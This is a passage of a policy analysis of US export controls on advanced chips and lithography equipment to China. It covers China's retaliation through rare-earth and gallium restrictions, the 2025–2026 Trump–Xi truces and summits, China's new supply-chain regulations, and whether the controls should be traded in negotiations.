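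Critics can fairly reply that seven years is a short time in EUV development, which took ASML and its partners about two decades. China's immersion machines also arrived earlier than some forecasters expected.

Finally, independence has to come soon enough to outweigh what China loses in the meantime. Suppose the controls bring self-sufficiency forward from 2040 to 2034. China would have less computing power until 2034, and the United States would lose six years of sales and influence after that. Whether the controls are worth it depends on which years matter more. If Epoch is right about Huawei, China's shortfall in computing power for the rest of this decade is very large. The critics' case is much stronger for ordinary chipmaking equipment, where China is catching up quickly and foreign companies may never regain their customers.

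Sales data for each type of chipmaking machine could separate the effect of the controls from that of Beijing's own policy. If the controls were the main cause of Chinese toolmakers' gains, their market share should have grown fastest, starting in late 2022, in the types of machine that foreigners stopped selling. If subsidies were the main cause, their share should have grown about as quickly in machines that foreigners still offered. The data would need to cover late 2022 to early 2025, because the half-domestic rule favours Chinese machines of both kinds from 2025 onwards. Companies mostly do not publish these figures.

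China came to dominate solar panels and batteries without a foreign embargo to push it, so state support and a huge home market can be enough. They have achieved much less in airliners, even though Chinese airlines are eager for planes. The comparison is rough, but advanced lithography seems closer to airliners, since both depend on thousands of specialised parts that have to work together.

Beijing's resistance to the H20 and H200 suggests that lifting the controls now would probably not stop China's effort to produce its own chips, even if the controls helped start it.

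### Retaliation with minerals

China's strongest means of making the controls costly is its hold on minerals. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of car motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. It also produces nearly all the world's gallium, which goes into radar and power electronics. These restrictions have often followed American ones closely:

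| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Restricts HBM and more chipmaking equipment | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs | Requires licences for certain rare earths |
| September and October 2025 | Extends the Entity List to affiliates | Widens its rare-earth controls and applies them abroad |
| November 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule | Suspends the October controls and the ban on the three minerals |
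| November 2026 | Restricts chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Extends both suspensions into January 2027 |

China's October 2025 export controls borrowed from American law. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* says this was the first time China's commerce ministry had applied its export controls outside the country. The controls covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much like the US foreign direct product rule. They also included a rule on companies half owned by listed companies, which the law firm calls a direct response to the US affiliates rule.

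Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea at the end of that month. Each side gave up a measure it had only just started to use, and the United States kept its main controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Washington conceded fairly little, but Beijing learned that threatening to cut off minerals could get an export control suspended within weeks.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November, including at the White House in September (pictured in Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). The original truce was for one year, but on 9 November China extended its suspension of the rare-earth controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American suspension of the affiliates rule ends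 on the same day, so each government can wait to see what the other does before deciding whether to end its own suspension.

A week later, the United States tested the truce by issuing the rule on overseas data centres just as Trump was leaving for China, as The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported. The rule took effect on the day he was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that American officials were preparing for a Chinese response and that the administration was divided over how to regulate sales of advanced chips.

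China had threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).

This is some evidence that Washington can tighten controls during trade talks without losing its supply of minerals. But it is a single case, and Beijing may be waiting to see how strictly BIS applies the rule. Two-month extensions let Beijing change course easily.

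### China's new supply-chain rules

Beijing can also punish companies that obey American law. In April 2026 it issued two sets of regulations for this purpose. One, on supply-chain security, lets the government investigate a foreign company that breaks off "normal transactions" with Chinese customers and causes or threatens substantial harm to China's supply chains. China can restrict the company's trade and investment in the country or forbid Chinese organisations to deal with it, according to Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, which includes an English translation.

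The other set targets foreign laws that China considers improperly applied outside the countries that made them. It creates a "malicious entity list" for companies and people who help carry out such laws, and confirms that Chinese companies can sue them for damages. The law firm Steptoe noted soon afterwards that China had not yet formally identified any foreign measure under these rules.

If the MATCH Act becomes law, a Dutch toolmaker that keeps repairing machines in Shanghai would risk American penalties. If it stops, China may bar it from the market, and the factory may sue. The company can ask Beijing for permission to follow the American rule, but Beijing has little reason to grant it because the rule is meant to damage Chinese factories.

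A company with a large business in the United States would probably still obey Washington, but it might do so quietly. Steptoe warns that citing foreign sanctions when ending a contract may expose a company to penalties it could avoid by giving a business reason. American officials would then find it harder to tell which companies were complying.

The supply-chain regulations may also hinder checks on customers. Zhong Lun describes their article on collecting supply-chain information in China as an explicit ban on unauthorised investigations. Steptoe reads it more narrowly, as a reminder that such work must follow existing Chinese law, and the text supports Steptoe's reading. Even so, the article gives Chinese companies a convenient reason to refuse when foreign suppliers ask who will use the chips. Mondaq adds that executives and compliance staff may be personally exposed under the new rules,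 which is likely to discourage them from asking.

### What bargaining does to allies and companies

An ally that joins a control loses sales immediately and may face Chinese retaliation, but it benefits only while the control lasts. If its ministers think there is a 20 percent chance each year that Washington will trade the control away, the chance that it survives five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so they may reasonably prefer to wait.

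Allies must also consider whether an American deal with China would protect them. When China extended its suspensions of mineral export controls for the United States in November 2026, it was unclear whether Japan would get similar relief on rare earths. The Netherlands had no such protection in the Nexperia dispute. An American promise to include allies in any mineral deal might do more to keep them aligned with the United States than further pressure would.

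Complying with export controls costs companies money and loses them customers, so a company that expects a control to be dropped at the next summit has good reason to keep its Chinese sales staff, hold stock nearby and lobby for an exception. A company that leaves the market early may lose orders to a slower rival when the rules change. Frequent reversals also let Chinese buyers stock up whenever a control lapses.

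### Should the controls be for sale?

The best argument for bargaining is that the controls lose their value over time. If China will make its own immersion machines in large numbers by the mid-2030s, a ban on selling them will have little effect by then, so Washington might as well trade it for something now. The United States also needs time to build its own mines and refineries. Suspending the affiliates rule for a year in return for a year of rare earths was arguably sensible, because a sudden shortage of magnets could have stopped American factories within months. Beijing also has no reason to make concessions if it believes they will never loosen the controls.

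Opponents of bargaining reply that the controls are meant to protect security. If advanced chips help China design weapons, its promise to buy more soybeans does not make the chips safer to sell. Allies gave security as their reason for joining, and would be harder to persuade next time if the United States traded the controls away. Concessions also reward retaliation. Within six months of the 2025 truce, China wrote new powers of retaliation into law, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

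The United States can restore a suspended rule about as quickly as China can restore a suspended mineral ban, so trading one suspension for the other leaves neither side much worse off if the deal fails. But chips and machines are hard to take back once delivered. An H200 sent to Beijing will run for years and a lithography machine for decades, while China can stop a shipment of gallium next month. Trading hardware for a two-month suspension would therefore be a bad bargain for the United States unless it got something equally hard to take back, such as a large stockpile of minerals delivered before the first chip left.
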